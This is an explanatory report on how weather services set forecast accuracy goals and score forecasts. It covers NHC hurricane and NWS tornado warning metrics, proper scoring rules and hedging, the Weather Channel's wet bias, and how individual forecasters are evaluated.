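A skill goal would therefore have been fairer to the forecasters, but it would have hidden the larger errors that users faced. The official wind error at 120 hours rose by 50%, from an average of 13.6 knots in 2020–24 to 20.4 knots in 2025, while skill rose from 32% to 46%. Skill is measured against a baseline built on past storms, which does very badly when many storms strengthen suddenly, so a forecaster who predicts even some of the strengthening gains skill. A service needs to report both measures, because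 raw error describes the accuracy users got and skill is a better guide to how well the forecasters did.

Neither kind of goal covers the warnings themselves. Tropical Storm Imelda formed off the Texas coast in September 2019, and the NHC had not forecast its development. The NHC issued its only tropical storm warning for Imelda 18 minutes before tropical storm conditions were reported on the coast, although it aims to warn 36 hours ahead. It scores forecasts only for existing tropical cyclones, so missing Imelda's formation did not count. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the three official forecasts for Imelda scored better than the five-year average. Imelda caused five deaths and $5 billion in damage. NOAA replied that all the deaths and most of the damage came from flooding, for which local offices had issued watches and warnings, which is a fair defense of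 the service as a whole but not of how the NHC's forecasts are scored.

The same audit found that the NHC had not given more notice in its watches and warnings since 2010, although by 2023 its 72-hour forecast was about as accurate as its 48-hour forecast had been in 2010. NHC officials said it was not clear that users wanted more notice, and that the added uncertainty might make the warnings less useful. Emergency managers in two southeastern states told the auditors that the standard watches and warnings generally came too late for evacuation decisions, so they relied on other products. The GPRA goals gave the NHC no reason to find out whether earlier warnings would be more useful, because issuing them would not change either score.

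### Tornado goals

For tornadoes, the NWS sets goals for the warnings themselves: a probability of detection of at least 72%, an average lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of no more than 71%. Since October 2007 forecasters have drawn each warning around the threatened area instead of issuing it for whole counties. To calculate the official probability of detection, the agency now divides each tornado's life into one-minute segments, finds the share covered by a warning, and averages those shares over all tornadoes in the year.

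The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, an independent research organization, to write the evaluation it published in July 2025. The evaluation covers data up to fiscal 2022. From fiscal 2011 to 2022, the only goal the agency usually met was the false alarm goal, which it met in 9 of 12 years. Performance varied greatly between local offices, even where tornadoes were about equally common, and the evaluators could not identify the reason.

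They also found that the public had been reading the wrong definition of lead time. NOAA's public website and its budget documents defined it as the time between the warning and the tornado. Since fiscal 2008, however, the NWS has calculated an average over all the segments, counting any segment without a warning as zero. The difference matters most when a warning comes late. On December 13, 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. By the public definition the lead time was zero. By the agency's method the tornado had 17 segments, counting both the first and the last minute. The first seven score 0, and the remaining ten score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Their sum is 45, and

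45 / 17 = 2.65 minutes.

Someone near the end of the path did have nine minutes' notice, and NOAA defended the average as closer to the warning that people at a given place receive. But a reader who relied on the published definition would have thought the average warning came earlier than it did. The evaluators put the overstatement since 2017 at 0.85 minutes, or 12%. That implies an average of about 7 minutes by the published definition and about 8 by the official one, both well below 13.

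The official figure also rises when tornadoes last longer. If a warning comes 10 minutes before a tornado that lasts 20 minutes, the lead time grows steadily from 10 minutes at the start of the path to 30 at the end, and averages 20. Each extra minute on the ground adds half a minute to the score, even though the forecaster has done nothing different.

Most tornadoes are weak, so weak tornadoes dominate all three measures. The NWS rates tornadoes from EF0 to EF5 by the damage they do, and about 3% are rated EF3 or higher. The agency has met its lead time goal for these stronger tornadoes since 2008. Missing a brief EF0 tornado in a field counts as much as missing an EF5 tornado in a city, which NWS staff have complained about. In *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Schoor, Gibbs and Camp proposed scoring each five-minute stretch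 of a tornado's path by multiplying its damage rating by the lead time, with lead time capped at 25 minutes. They then rescale the score between a best and a worst value for that rating, and an unwarned tornado gets zero.

Their proposal shows how hard it is to build such a measure. They chose the penalties for missing strong tornadoes by judgment. For an EF5, the best value is 125 and the worst is −200, so a warning issued at the moment the tornado arrives would score 200 / 325, or 62% of full marks. For an EF1, with values of 25 and −10, it would score 29%. A warning that gave no notice would therefore score higher for the more dangerous tornado. False alarms would still need a separate measure.

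### Lives and losses

The 2017 law that told NOAA to improve its hurricane forecasts also gave it the goal of reducing deaths and economic losses from tornadoes. The evaluators pointed out that the agency has no official measure of either. NWS staff told them that the agency has little control over what a tornado does, and that deaths and losses vary widely from year to year. The evaluators replied that other agencies with the same problem track both outcomes they only partly control and work they control directly.

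NOAA accepted five of the six recommendations in full but only part of this one. It argued that warnings can't prevent most economic losses, because those losses are damage to buildings. Deaths are also a poor yearly measure because fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and half of the deadly ones kill a single person. NOAA offered to test a measure of deaths internally and suggested dividing deaths by the number of tornadoes or by the total length of their paths, much as highway safety officials do with traffic deaths. It also proposed measuring whether warnings lead to informed decisions.

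NOAA's argument is right about property but weaker on deaths, because a death count too noisy to judge a single year can still be useful over ten. But a raw count cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effects of the tornado's strength, the time of day and access to shelter. To do that, NOAA would need data on how people respond to warnings, which the evaluators found the NWS does not collect.

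### What changed in 2012

The tornado goals also coincided with a sudden change in the warnings. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined all the warnings and tornadoes in the agency's database from 1986 to 2016. Because the official definitions changed during that time, they classified every tornado the same way, by whether a warning came before it touched down, while it was on the ground or not at all.

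| Year | Warning before | Warning during | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2% | 7.7% | 66.1% |
| 2003 | 71.6% | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| 2011 | 70.1% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| 2012 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 2014 | 46.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

For tornadoes warned in advance, the average notice was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no significant trend, and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. Forecasters also issued fewer and shorter warnings. Many had previously lasted 45 minutes, but after 2011 most lasted about 30. The average duration fell about four minutes below the previous trend, a drop equal to more than 20 years of the earlier gradual shortening.

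Until 2007 the official lead time was an average over all tornadoes, with zero for any tornado that had no warning in advance. It therefore equals a product:

official lead time = share of tornadoes warned in advance × average notice for those tornadoes.

For 2011, with the average notice for the whole earlier period, this gives 0.701 × 18.8 = 13.2 minutes. For 2016, with the average notice for 2012 to 2016, it gives 0.502 × 15.6 = 7.8 minutes. If only the share of tornadoes warned in advance had fallen, the 2016 result would have been 0.502 × 18.8 = 9.4 minutes. So about 3.7 of the 5.4 minutes lost came from the drop in that share, and only about 1.6 from shorter notice. The segment method now in use gives somewhat higher figures, but it also combines the share warned in advance with the length of notice.

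The official lead time rose considerably between 1986 and the early 2000s because forecasters gave advance warning of many more tornadoes. The notice they gave stayed about the same. From 1986 to 2011 the average notice was nearly identical for tornadoes rated 0, 1, 2 and 3, although stronger tornadoes were more likely to have a warning in advance.

The shorter lead times may have mattered less than the missed warnings. Brooks and Correia cite earlier research by Simmons and Sutter, who found that deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes, with little or no benefit beyond that. A household that had 15 or 16 minutes of warning instead of 19 was therefore probably not much worse off. A household that got no warning was much worse off, although most of the newly unwarned tornadoes were weak.

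### Ability and threshold

A fall in detection might mean that forecasters had become worse at recognizing tornadoes, or that they now wanted more evidence before warning. Brooks and Correia distinguish these explanations with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster could reduce the radar images, spotter reports and other information about a storm to one number for the strength of the evidence for a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes have higher numbers on average than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages in standard deviations, written d′, measures the forecaster's ability to tell the groups apart. Better radar or better science increases d′. The threshold above which the forecaster issues a warning is a choice. With the same ability, a higher threshold means fewer false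 alarms and more missed tornadoes.

Suppose there are 1,000 storms for which forecasters seriously consider a warning, and 100 of them produce tornadoes. That one-in-ten share is the assumption in the paper, whose authors call it arbitrary but say that it does not affect the direction of the results. Let d′ be 1.35, the upper end of their estimate for 2008 to 2011. The theory then gives these results for two thresholds:

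| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned of | 70 | 50 |
| Tornadoes missed | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 184 | 80 |
| False alarm ratio | 72% | 61% |

The forecasters are equally skilled in both columns. Raising the threshold prevents 104 false alarms but leads to 20 more missed tornadoes, or about five fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated this for tornado warnings.

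When the researchers plotted each year's results, the points for the early 1990s moved toward higher d′, most likely because the NWS was installing Doppler radars. In the late 1990s the points moved along a curve of constant d′ as the threshold for warning fell, and forecasters caught many more tornadoes with only slightly more false alarms. After 2011 the points moved back along nearly the same curve. The researchers concluded that forecasters' ability had not changed but their threshold had risen.

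The critical success index supports them. It follows directly from the other two scores:

critical success index = 1 / (1/detection + 1/(1 − false alarm ratio) − 1).

Schoor and colleagues report that the official probability of detection fell from 75% in 2011 to 57% in 2013, then stayed fairly steady until 2017. They report an average false alarm ratio of 73% for 2010 to 2012 and 70% for 2015 to 2017. These figures give a critical success index of about 25% for the earlier period and 24% for the later one, so overall quality barely changed even though detection fell.

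However, the false alarm ratio fell little for the amount of detection lost. In theory, detection should have fallen about twice as much as the ratio, and Brooks and Correia thought that the data fit this. The three-point drop in the ratio that Schoor and colleagues report is much smaller than the theory implies, partly because their first period already includes 2012. The shorter warnings may be another reason. If a tornado forms 35 minutes into a 45-minute warning, it counts as a hit. If the warning lasts 30 minutes and isn't renewed, the same tornado is a miss and the warning is a false alarm. Shortening warnings can therefore lower detection without lowering the false alarm ratio, even if forecasters require the same amount of evidence to issue them.

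Meeting both goals also requires a certain level of forecasting ability. Warnings with exactly 72% detection and a 71% false alarm ratio would have a critical success index of 26%, slightly higher than the agency achieved before or after the change. At a fixed level of ability, moving the warning threshold could help forecasters meet one goal only by making it harder to meet the other. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the two goals jointly and using d′ or the critical success index to track ability separately from the threshold.

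### Did the goals cause the change?

Changes in the storms are unlikely to explain why the share of tornadoes warned in advance and the false alarm ratio both fell after 2012. The mix of tornadoes by strength and duration stayed almost the same, and Brooks and Correia calculate that the change in strength accounts for less than 10% of the fall in the share warned in advance. The later years had fewer large outbreaks, but earlier research had found more misses and more false alarms on days without outbreaks. Fewer outbreaks should therefore have raised the false alarm ratio, but it fell.

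A better candidate is the aftermath of the tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Official reviews of that spring's tornadoes called for fewer false alarms, and tornado warnings changed within a year. Nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms in the agency's severe thunderstorm warnings, and their scores changed little or not at all in 2012. A new radar or a general change in how forecasters worked would probably have affected both kinds of warning. The default warning length was also shortened, and the paper does not cleanly separate the effect of that change from the effect of the higher threshold.

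The false alarm goal may have contributed to the change. It gave officials a number to improve, and it is the only one of the three goals that the NWS has usually met since. But the change made the agency's goals for detection and lead time harder to reach, and managers who cared only about their official results would probably not have accepted that to meet one goal. The evidence fits a response to public criticism better than an attempt to game the targets.

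This is still an inference, because Brooks and Correia worked out what the agency valued from the warnings it issued and did not interview forecasters. Evaluators from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General did conduct interviews, and the people they spoke to acknowledged the decline, but the evaluators could not determine its cause. Whatever the cause, the goals did not correct the decline, and detection and lead time stayed below target for more than a decade.

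### Targets for aviation forecasts

Aviation targets are instead based on how large an error pilots and airlines can tolerate. The international rules for aviation weather services are in Annex 3 of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Annex 3 long included a table of "operationally desirable" accuracy for airport forecasts. For example, wind direction should be within 20 degrees and wind speed within 5 knots in 80% of cases. The reasoning is that errors of this size matter little compared with the other uncertainties of a flight.

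Such a target is easy to explain to a user, unlike a critical success index. But it has no baseline, so forecasters can meet it easily at an airport with steady trade winds and struggle to meet it at one in a mountain valley. It also counts an error of 6 knots the same as one of 40. The figures are guidance rather than binding standards, and the organization doesn't penalize a service that falls short. Any penalty has to come from the service's own regulator or customers.

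### After a missed target

In the United States, too, missing a target has mostly indirect consequences. A missed goal appears in the budget documents, often with an explanation, and Department of Commerce officials review progress every year with the White House budget office. The procedure the department describes includes no automatic cut or penalty.

Forecasters missed the National Hurricane Center's goal of 13 knots for hurricane wind error in 2009, 2010 and 2011, and the center's table shows a goal of 15 knots for 2012. The change could be a sensible correction, given how much the errors vary from year to year, or a way to avoid a fourth miss. A goal for skill would have made it easier to tell, because it would have shown whether the misses were due to difficult storms or poor forecasts.

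A long run of missed targets can lead to an investigation. The tornado evaluation led to press coverage, six recommendations and a requirement that NOAA produce an action plan within 60 days. NOAA promised to make the public definition of lead time match its calculations and to review which lead time measures it should use. Before that, the department's own summaries, which rate broad objectives rather than single goals, had given little sign of trouble. In fiscal 2022, the objective that includes weather forecasts was rated "noteworthy progress", although the NWS missed its goals for tornado detection and lead time that year.

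## Which scores reward an honest forecast?

After 2011, tornado forecasters wanted more evidence before they issued a warning, and their scores changed accordingly. This wasn't dishonest, because a warning is a decision and someone has to choose how much evidence is enough. A forecaster who gives a probability, however, is stating a belief, and a badly chosen score can reward them for stating something else. Meteorologists call this hedging.

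### The best report under the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and reports q. If it rains, the Brier score for the day is (1 − q)², and if it stays dry the score is q². The forecaster therefore expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

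Now replace the squared difference with the plain difference between probability and outcome. The expected score becomes

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

which is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is always at one end. For a belief of 30% the line is 0.3 + 0.4q, and the best report is 0%. The honest report would score 0.42 instead of 0.30. Anyone who believes more than 50% should say 100%. Tests that give no credit for an unanswered question reward guessing by language models in a similar way.

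A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Brier was already trying to reward honest forecasts in 1950. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, credit the idea of a proper score to Murphy and Epstein's 1967 work on hedging and to Gneiting and Raftery, whose 2007 review is the standard account among statisticians.

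A proper score may penalize exaggeration only slightly. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected penalty is the square of the exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% but reports 40% therefore worsens their expected score only from 0.21 to 0.22, and may accept that if they have another reason to exaggerate.

The same problem arises when the forecast is a single number. Squared error rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, and absolute error rewards forecasting the median. If there is a 60% chance of no rain and a 40% chance of 10 millimeters, the mean is 4 millimeters and the median is zero. The National Hurricane Center's wind goal uses absolute error, so a forecaster who sees a 70% chance that a storm stays at 80 knots and a 30% chance that it jumps to 110 does best to forecast 80 and leave out the possible jump. Taggart (2021), in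 *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, says that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

### When to warn, if the score is all that matters

Forecasters can't shade a yes-or-no warning, but they can choose when to issue one. Suppose a season's warnings have produced H hits and F false alarms, and there were E events in all. Hits and misses add up to E, so the critical success index is J = H / (E + F). The forecaster is considering one more warning, for a storm with probability p. On average it adds p to the hits and 1 − p to the false alarms, while E stays the same. The index rises if

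p / (1 − p) > J, or equivalently p > J / (1 + J).

A forecaster who adds warnings until another would no longer raise the index reaches its highest attainable value, J, and warns whenever the probability is above J / (1 + J). If J is 0.25, the cutoff is 20%.

This formula does not include the cost of a false alarm to the user. A 20% cutoff suits someone whose loss would be five times the cost of protection, but it is probably too high for a hospital that could lose patients. The cutoff also rises as forecasters improve. If better radar raised the best attainable index to 0.5, forecasters would have to wait for a 33% chance before issuing a warning, even though the costs and potential losses of the people under the storm had not changed.

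The hypothetical tornado forecasters in the previous section could game the index this way. Their lower threshold produced 124 more warnings than the higher one, and 20 of those (16%) were followed by a tornado. Dropping all 124 would raise the index from 25% to 28% but leave 20 more tornadoes without a warning.

Peirce's score has a different cutoff. It divides false alarms by the number of cases without an event, so an extra warning raises the expected score whenever the event's probability is above its long-run frequency, which was 1.8% for Finley's tornadoes. Taggart and Loveday show that a family of scores works like this, including SEEPS, which researchers widely use to compare rain forecasts from physics-based and machine-learned models. These scores are "equitable", meaning that someone who always issues the same forecast gets the same expected score whichever forecast it is.

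Under such a score, the best forecast depends on the local climate as well as on what the forecaster believes. In a two-category version, a forecaster who sees a 40% chance of rain gets the best expected score by forecasting "rain" in a town where it rains on 10% of days and "dry" where it rains on 70%. Taggart and Loveday found that SEEPS likewise can favor much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even when the forecaster's beliefs are identical. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by shifting its forecasts, without making it any better at predicting rain.

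In principle, the National Weather Service's rules do allow forecasters to deliberately over-forecast a rare event when a miss would be expensive for users, as with fog at airports. This is honest as long as users know that the warning has a low threshold.

### Judging forecasts after a disaster

After a disaster, people ask whether anyone forecast it, but few check what the same forecaster said on the days when nothing happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, used a simulation to show how this affects the ranking of forecasters. Each of their 10,000 observations was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster reported exactly the predictable part, another always gave the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", added 2.5 to the predictable part. That is a large exaggeration, since the observations have a standard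 deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the extreme cases alone. Observations in the top 5% usually got there partly by chance, which no forecaster could have predicted. The best possible forecast therefore looks timid in hindsight, averaging only 0.67 when the observation was 2. The effect fades as outcomes become more predictable.

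After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over what they had told the public. The scientists' acquittal became final only in 2015.

The mathematics gives the best hedge exactly. Suppose the people doing the scoring keep every case in which the event happened but only a share a of the others. A forecaster who believes p should then report

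p / (p + a(1 − p)).

With a = 0, the best report for any possible event is 100%. With a = 0.2, someone who believes an event has a 10% chance should report 36%.

Developers of AI rain models often select cases in this way because heavy rain is rare and a model needs examples of it. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation...*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences for nowcasting, which means forecasting the next minutes to hours. They trained the same model twice on German data, once with rainy cases over-represented and once without, and tested both versions on both kinds of data. Both versions seemed to forecast too little rain on the rain-rich test and too much light rain on the realistic one.

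A developer who relied on the rain-rich test would adjust the model in the wrong direction. When the researchers varied one setting of the model, most scores on the rain-rich test were best at its largest value, while calibration and the better-designed scores on the realistic test were best at the smallest. They could recover the realistic scores by weighting each case by one divided by its chance of selection, but nobody can reconstruct those chances for SEVIR, a popular benchmark of storm images. Metzl and colleagues object to testing on rain-rich data but not to training on it, which improved the forecasts of rain while modestly worsening calibration.

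### Stressing extremes without selecting them

Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is safer, but competitors can still manipulate which cases are scored. Taggart imagines an agency that will keep an expensive forecasting system, B, only if it beats a cheap automated one, A, at forecasting heavy rain. The agency might score only the hours for which either system forecast at least 20 millimeters. B's staff can then add an hour to the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 whenever they expect that number to beat A's. If the agency scores only the hours when A forecast at least 20, B's staff can't affect the selection, but A's developers can cap every forecast at 19.9 so that no hours are scored.

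The remedy is to score every case and put the emphasis on the thresholds that matter. Consider a forecaster who gives a probability for every possible amount of rain. For any amount z, the forecast implies a probability F(z) that the rain will not exceed z, and that probability has a Brier score. Adding up these scores over all amounts, with a weight w(z) for each, gives the threshold-weighted score:

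∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here y is the observed rain, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y was no more than z and 0 otherwise. Setting w to 1 above 20 millimeters and to 0 below emphasizes heavy rain. Dry days still count, so a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of more than 20 millimeters on a day that stayed dry receives a penalty of 0.09 at the 20-millimeter mark. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a weighted score of this kind put the extremist back in last place, with a score of 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the best possible forecast.

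Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for single-number forecasts. Taggart later found one, which splits the squared error into a part for each range of values. Here is the part for temperatures above 40°C:

| Forecast | Observed | Squared error | Part above 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 38 | 9 | 0 |
| 41 | 44 | 9 | 9 |
| 38 | 43 | 25 | 9 |
| 43 | 38 | 25 | 21 |

The penalty for the missed hot day counts only the three degrees by which the observation passed 40°C. The false alarm gets a larger penalty, which removes the gain from exaggerating, so the forecaster's best report is still the mean of what he or she expects. If users each act when the forecast passes some temperature of their own, the part of the score above 40°C measures how much worse off those with thresholds above 40°C are than they would have been with a perfect forecast, averaged over those thresholds.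 Australia's Bureau of Meteorology now uses the score to check whether forecasters improve on automated guidance in extreme heat.

Weighting does not add data, however. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts, weighted scores did not consistently beat ordinary ones. If the threshold is so high that no observation in the sample reaches it, a weighted score favors the forecast that gave the extreme event the lower probability. By contrast, *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports a case in which weighted scores identified the better forecast more often as the threshold rose, while unweighted scores almost never identified it. Weighting seems to help when forecasts differ only in the extremes and the sample includes enough extreme events.

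### The wet bias

The best-known example of apparent hedging comes from the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 rain probabilities from the channel's website with hourly rain records. They collected the forecasts daily from November 2004 to January 2006, for 42 places and from the same day to nine days ahead. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time, and in the warm season the gap was nearly nine percentage points. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

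The bias only slightly worsened the channel's Brier score, the usual measure. The same-day score was 0.095. Relabeling all the 20% forecasts as 5.5% would have lowered it to about 0.089 and raised skill from 36% to 40%.

It is not clear that the bias was deliberate. According to Bickel and Kim, the channel's forecasters did not set the probabilities directly. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program made the smallest adjustment to the numbers that fit the new words. The program appeared to treat all chances below 30% as nearly the same, and the researchers thought the bias could be a by-product. A passage from the journalist Nate Silver's book, quoted by Econlib, describes the bias as deliberate and says the channel is willing to admit it. Bruce Rose, a former vice president there, told Silver that with an unbiased rain forecast "we'd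 probably be in trouble", according to *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), an excerpt on Judith Curry's blog. Rose also explained the forecasting procedure to Bickel and Kim. Both accounts may be true, since a company has little reason to fix errors that its customers prefer.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a larger study, found a smaller wet bias in nearly 13 million forecasts for 734 stations from late 2008 to late 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were too wet by about two percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 in the first study. The new data left out same-day forecasts, where the bias had been large. National Weather Service forecasts were too dry by 1.7 to 6 points, though the agency's website usually hid chances below 20% and the researchers counted those as zero.

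They also confirmed a plainer case of hedging, in which The Weather Channel intentionally avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would take this to mean the forecaster didn't know. Rain fell in only about 22% of the periods covered, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual.

Newer figures from Britain do not show that forecasts are miscalibrated, because perfectly calibrated forecasts could produce them. Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* reports a University of Reading comparison in which the BBC Weather and Met Office apps rated rain more likely than not 17% of the time, and it rained 12% of the time. If the apps gave a 60% chance each time they rated rain more likely than not, those forecasts would account for rain about 10% of the time. The remaining 2% could come from times when they gave a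 low chance.

Defenders of the wet bias argue that people resent unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need. *That's not what my app says* offers some support. In its survey, a significant majority did not consider a rain forecast inaccurate if it stayed dry where they were but rained nearby. If the defenders are right, a company that wants satisfied customers should overstate the chance of rain.

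The argument for erring toward rain works for a rain icon, which is a decision made for the user and can reasonably have a low threshold, but not for a percentage. Someone who takes an umbrella at 20% has already allowed for how much they hate getting wet, and a forecaster who inflates 5% to 20% allows for it a second time. The inflated forecast does more harm to a roofer who stays home because of it and loses a day's pay.

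### Limits of proper scores

Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose that over ten days one forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of 90% nine times and 0.1% once, while another gives it 65% every time. The first has the better Brier score, 0.109 against 0.123. The second has the better logarithmic score, 0.43 against 0.79, because the logarithmic score penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily. Both forecasters may have been honest, and which is better depends on how much damage one confident mistake does.

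A proper score can also penalize overestimates and underestimates unequally. If the true chance is 10%, the logarithmic score penalizes the error of forecasting 5% about twice as much as the error of forecasting 15%. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that such asymmetries are common and that they make hedging possible when conditions change between the past data and the forecast. A proper score discourages forecasters from misreporting a definite belief, but it gives less protection against hedging when they suspect that the old data no longer apply.

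A proper score also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Forecasting 5% when the true probability is 1% worsens the Brier score by only 0.0016 on average, but that error may decide whether a campsite is evacuated. The Bureau of Meteorology therefore also plots the average score at each decision threshold, in what Loveday and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. Users can find the threshold at which they would act and see which forecast scores better there.

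The last difficulty is that it can take years of forecasts to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% every day, and one forecaster says 30% while a rival says 35%. The honest forecaster's expected advantage is 0.05² = 0.0025 a day, but the daily difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The expected advantage takes roughly 1,340 days, or more than three and a half years, to reach twice its standard error, and longer if wet days come in runs. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, collected about a year of forecasts from the National Weather Service and the main broadcasters in Oklahoma City to find out who was best, and found no clear answer.

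## What happens to forecasters who do well or badly?

Even a year of forecasts may not show which of two services is better, and a single forecaster works only some of the shifts. The National Weather Service (NWS) does not let managers base rating criteria on an individual forecaster's scores. Managers may still treat a score as a sign of excellence or of a need for improvement, and an exceptional score can count in part toward an award.

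The National Weather Service has had this rule for more than two decades, and its *Verification Procedures* (2003) contained nearly the same words. In 2003 the agency promised to safeguard individual scores as a private matter between employees and office management, but it now tells managers that they should keep the scores confidential. For airport forecasts, passwords protect individual scores. An office's managers and its aviation specialist can see results sorted by forecaster, while everyone else can see only their own results and the office's total.

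Awards at the National Weather Service are modest. The checklist that regional headquarters use to inspect offices, published in *Office Evaluation* (2021), lists limits of $1,000 at a time and $2,000 a year for one type of cash award. Managers can also grant time off, up to 40 hours at once and 80 a year. Supervisors rate employees and must discuss performance with each one at least twice a year.

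### Adjusting for difficulty

The NWS gives two reasons for its rule. First, scores alone seldom measure the full quality of a set of forecasts, because a forecaster also has to analyze data, interpret guidance and produce forecasts that people can use. Second, forecasters differ in how many forecasts they write, how good their guidance is, what their local climate is like and how many rare events they face.

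The first reason applies to nearly every measure of work, and employers elsewhere routinely use imperfect measures. The second is stronger, but services can partly adjust for difficulty. In 2003 the NWS was comparing its temperature forecasts with statistical guidance for the same days, so both were judged on the same mix of easy and hard days. It also calculated the average error separately for days when the forecaster had changed the guidance by at least 4°F, and for days when the temperature had changed by at least 10°F within 24 hours.

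None of these comparisons is quite fair to individual forecasters. If the guidance runs three degrees too warm in one valley, the forecaster there can easily improve on it, while a colleague with excellent guidance has little left to correct. Scoring only the days when the temperature changed a lot selects days by outcome, which favors anyone who habitually forecasts big changes, like the "extremist" in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. Scoring only the days when the forecaster made a large change to the guidance shows whether those changes helped, but a forecaster who never makes one gets no score.

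Even a perfect adjustment would leave too little data to judge individual forecasters. The Austin/San Antonio office has 11 meteorologists to cover six shifts a day, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, or about 200 shifts each a year. Suppose each shift produces one temperature forecast, a good forecaster beats the guidance by 0.2°F on average, and the gain varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2°F. It would take 400 forecasts, or two years, for the average gain to reach twice its standard error. Showing by the same standard that this forecaster is better than a colleague who gains 0.1°F would take 3,200 forecasts from each of them, or 16 years.

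There are even fewer cases of dangerous weather on which to judge a forecaster. If every forecaster in a group detected 72% of tornadoes in the long run, which is the national goal, and each faced five tornadoes, about one in five forecasters would detect all five and about one in seven would detect two or fewer. These differences would be due to luck, so a manager could not use them to rank the forecasters by skill.

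This is the best argument for the rule, although the NWS only hints at it by listing the number of forecasts among the things managers should consider. The agency concludes that there is "no substitute for sound supervisory judgment". Supervisors can also be wrong or have favorites, and a forecaster who suspects this can at least point to their scores.

### What a prize does to an honest score

A service that wanted to reward accuracy more strongly would face a different problem. A proper score encourages honesty when the reward rises and falls in proportion to the score, but a prize for the best score rewards only the top forecaster.

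Suppose a service gives a yearly prize for the lowest total Brier penalty, and on the last day one forecaster trails the leader by 0.05. Both believe there is a 30% chance of rain, and the leader reports 30%. If the trailing forecaster also reports 30%, the leader wins. If the trailing forecaster reports 10% and the day stays dry, which has a 70% chance, the leader's penalty is 0.09 and the other's is 0.01, so the trailing forecaster wins. If the gap were 0.1, no forecast could catch up on a dry day, so the best plan would be to report 40% and hope for rain. In both cases, the leader's honest 30% is the better forecast.

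A bonus for reaching a fixed score creates the same temptation for anyone close to the cutoff. The NWS largely avoids this because a high score is only one factor in a manager's decision, so forecasters have no exact cutoff to gamble on. A bonus based on the whole service's results would also remove most of the temptation, since one person can barely affect the total. But for the same reason, it would do little to reward good individual work.

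### Judging competence instead

Services can also hold forecasters to account by checking their competence. The World Meteorological Organization's competency standards require aviation forecasters to show, among other things, that they can monitor the weather continuously, warn of hazards and explain their forecasts to users. Annex 3, the international aviation rules that also list desirable accuracy, obliges states to meet these standards. The American Meteorological Society, a professional body, certifies broadcast forecasters who have the required education, pass an exam and submit their work for review. Neither scheme sets a minimum verification score.

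The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (2016) has a similar list for discussing how staff handled an event. It covers whether people used appropriate data, took steps to make up for missing data, noticed problems, told the right colleagues and responded well to surprises. Managers can use such standards, unlike a score, to judge a single night. A forecaster who checked the radar and gauges and made a reasonable decision has met the standards even if the storm died out.

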